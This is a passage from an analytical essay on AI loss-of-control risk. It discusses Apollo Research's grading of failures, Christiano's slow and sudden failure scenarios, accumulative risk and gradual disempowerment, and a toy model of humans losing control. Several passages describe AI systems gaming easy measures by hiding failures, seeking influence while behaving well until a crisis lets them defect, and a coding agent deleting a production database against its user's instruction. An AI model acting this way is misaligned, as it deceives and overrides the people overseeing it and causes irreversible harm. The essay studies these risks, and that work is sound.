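Risk researchers have tried to grade much larger failures. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research propose three grades. They start from a disagreement between existing definitions of loss of control. The Code defines it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report, a review by a large group of experts, adds that there must be "no clear path to regaining control", which excludes failures that people can easily reverse.

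The team reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, 12 of which were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. It then plotted the 12 by severity, meaning how many people a failure affects and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm.

| Grade | Meaning | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm, easy to contain | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult but possible to contain | 8 |
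| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent, such as human extinction | 4 |

Persistence differs from irreversibility because it concerns interrupting harm rather than undoing it. Stix and colleagues compare interrupting harm to stopping a row of dominoes partway, without standing the fallen ones back up. An agent that deletes a company's only backups leaves no ongoing harm to interrupt, so the failure has low persistence even though nobody can undo it. Of the terms used earlier, persistence is closest to the correction time, c.

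The two axes also separate less than they appear to. Because the scenarios rarely said how long the harm would last, the team used the same economic estimate for both axes, on the scale

score = 100 × log₁₀(dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴),

where $550 trillion scores 100. Every scenario therefore has the same score for persistence as for severity. Suppose one AI does $20 billion of damage in a minute and then stops, while another does $10 million of damage a day for 2,000 days because nobody can stop it. Both score 70 on each axis, although the second failure is far more persistent by the team's own definition.

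In practice, the size of the loss determines the grade. Stix and colleagues give a real example of a deviation in which a coding agent wiped a production database after its user had told it to change nothing. This failure gets the lowest grade even though it is about as concentrated as a failure can be when measured by number of actions.

All 12 scenarios are severe, and the team infers that researchers do not use "loss of control" for smaller events. That inference seems right, but it is little evidence about whether slow failures can be grave, because the method required outcomes with a monetary value. The team left out gradual human disempowerment as too uncertain, though it acknowledges that loss of control can be a "creeping problem" whose starting point is hard to identify.

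### Slow failures and sudden ones

Much of the thinking about slow AI catastrophes goes back to *What failure looks like* (2019), which Christiano wrote two years before he defined low-stakes situations. He described two alternatives to the scenario in which a powerful, malicious AI takes its creators by surprise, which he thought was probably not how things would go wrong.

In Christiano's slow failure, AI becomes very good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, while what people really want remains hard to measure. A police force might use AI to reduce complaints and reported crime. At first this also makes people safer, but later the system does better by hiding its failures and discouraging people from complaining. Something similar happens in companies and governments, and people gradually lose the ability to influence where society is going. For a while they notice such problems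 and choose better measures, but eventually the system becomes too complicated for them to correct. Christiano thought there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

In the sudden failure, training produces AI systems that seek influence and behave well as long as that is the best way to gain more influence. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack leaves people unable to recover if many automated systems fail together, and the AI systems stop cooperating.

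Slow and sudden failures can overlap. Christiano expected the slow failure to prepare the way for the sudden one, because a society that depends on automated systems it doesn't understand has little to fall back on. He also described a version without any visible disaster, in which leaders lose control over years and discover it suddenly when they give an order that nobody carries out.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes a similar distinction in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). A decisive risk is an abrupt catastrophe, typically caused by an extremely capable AI. An accumulative risk comes from many smaller harms, such as manipulation, insecurity and economic disruption, which weaken society until it collapses after a shock it would once have survived.

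### When small harms stop being repairable

Whether a diffuse failure can be as grave as a concentrated one depends on whether it weakens people's ability to repair the harm. If that ability stays the same, small harms build up only until repair keeps pace with them, but if the harms weaken it, they may build up without limit.

A simple model illustrates this. Suppose people lose 9 percentage points of their control over important institutions each year as AI takes over more decisions. They also regain 0.4 × H × (1 − H) a year, where H is the share of control they have lost. The formula includes H because they can regain only what they have lost, and 1 − H because they need their remaining control to regain any.

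| Control lost so far | Points regained in a year | Net loss if AI takes 9 points a year | Net loss if AI takes 11 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6 | 5.4 | 7.4 |
| 34% | 9.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 10.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| 70% | 8.4 | 0.6 | 2.6 |

A fairly small difference in the rate of harm determines whether the loss levels off or becomes total. At 9 points a year, the loss settles at about 34%. At 11 points a year, people eventually lose everything, because they can regain at most 10 points a year.

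The column for 9 points also contains Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk. If a shock raises the loss of control from 34% to 70%, people can no longer regain control as fast as they lose it, and the decline continues after the shock ends. The same shock would do no permanent damage in a society that had lost no control beforehand, because its loss would reach only 36% and soon return to about 34%.

The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured anything like H, but the model shows the condition under which a diffuse failure can in principle be as grave as a concentrated one. Degraded safety research plausibly meets that condition, because developers rely on such research to correct their next models. Most small harms probably don't meet it. For example, ten thousand illegible scans in an archive do not make it harder to rescan the next letter.

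*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, gives the most detailed argument that society as a whole meets the condition. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces human work and judgement, these institutions have less reason to respond to human wishes. The changes also reinforce one another, since people with less economic power have less influence over the laws that might protect them.

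In this account, harm can occur without any AI misbehaving. A company that replaces an accountant with a cheaper program may be acting sensibly and legally, and a reviewer would find nothing wrong with any single action. This is an extreme case of harm that is visible only when many actions are viewed together, so reviewing a random sample of individual actions would not reveal it.

Critics reply that people who own or govern obedient AI systems could use those systems to notice the drift and defend their interests. Kulveit answered such objections in a February 2025 essay, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*. He complained that people tend to assume another institution will solve the problem. They expect governments to deal with it when asked about the economy, but when asked about governments, they rely on some other institution that is under the same pressure.

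His answer is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that one institution will stay healthy while the rest decline. It does not refute the critics, though, because better tools could strengthen all the institutions at once. In the model, raising the factor from 0.4 to 0.6 would let people regain up to 15 points a year, which is enough to offset a loss of 11. The dispute is therefore largely about whether AI will improve people's ability to correct their institutions faster than it erodes that ability. Neither side has data to settle this, so gradual disempowerment is a coherent possibility but not an established danger.

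### What adoption is evidence of

All of the practical schemes include severity as a criterion, and most include whether the harm can be undone or stopped. This suggests that decision-makers need to know more than how many actions a failure took. None of the schemes uses Christiano's ρ, the largest harm that a single action could do, perhaps because it is hard to estimate before anything has gone wrong.

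The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the schemes are not independent. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes the phrase "serious and irreversible disruption", and the Code repeats it. The OECD's definition of a serious AI incident uses almost the same words, and the European Commission says it tries to follow the OECD's framework where possible. The shared wording may therefore reflect a single choice. The Code's drafters also wrote that they had to make difficult trade-offs under legal constraints, so its categories are partly the product of negotiation.

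The use of grades also does not show that failures fall into natural classes. Stix and colleagues draw the line between a deviation and a bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion, a figure they took from a 2011 US government assessment and adjusted for inflation. The original figure of $1 billion was for cyberattacks on data, and the assessment used $100 million for earthquakes and floods. The least expensive of the 12 scenarios costs about $30 billion, so they could have set the line twenty times higher without changing any scenario's grade. They say that their boundaries are not exact.

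Only evidence from actual failures could show whether "concentrated" and "diffuse" are separate classes or two ends of a scale. They would be separate classes if most incidents took either a handful of actions or many thousands, with few in between. Reports under the Code could eventually help to test this, since they record when each incident began and ended and what led to it. However, they would cover only the failures that developers notice, which are probably the more sudden ones.
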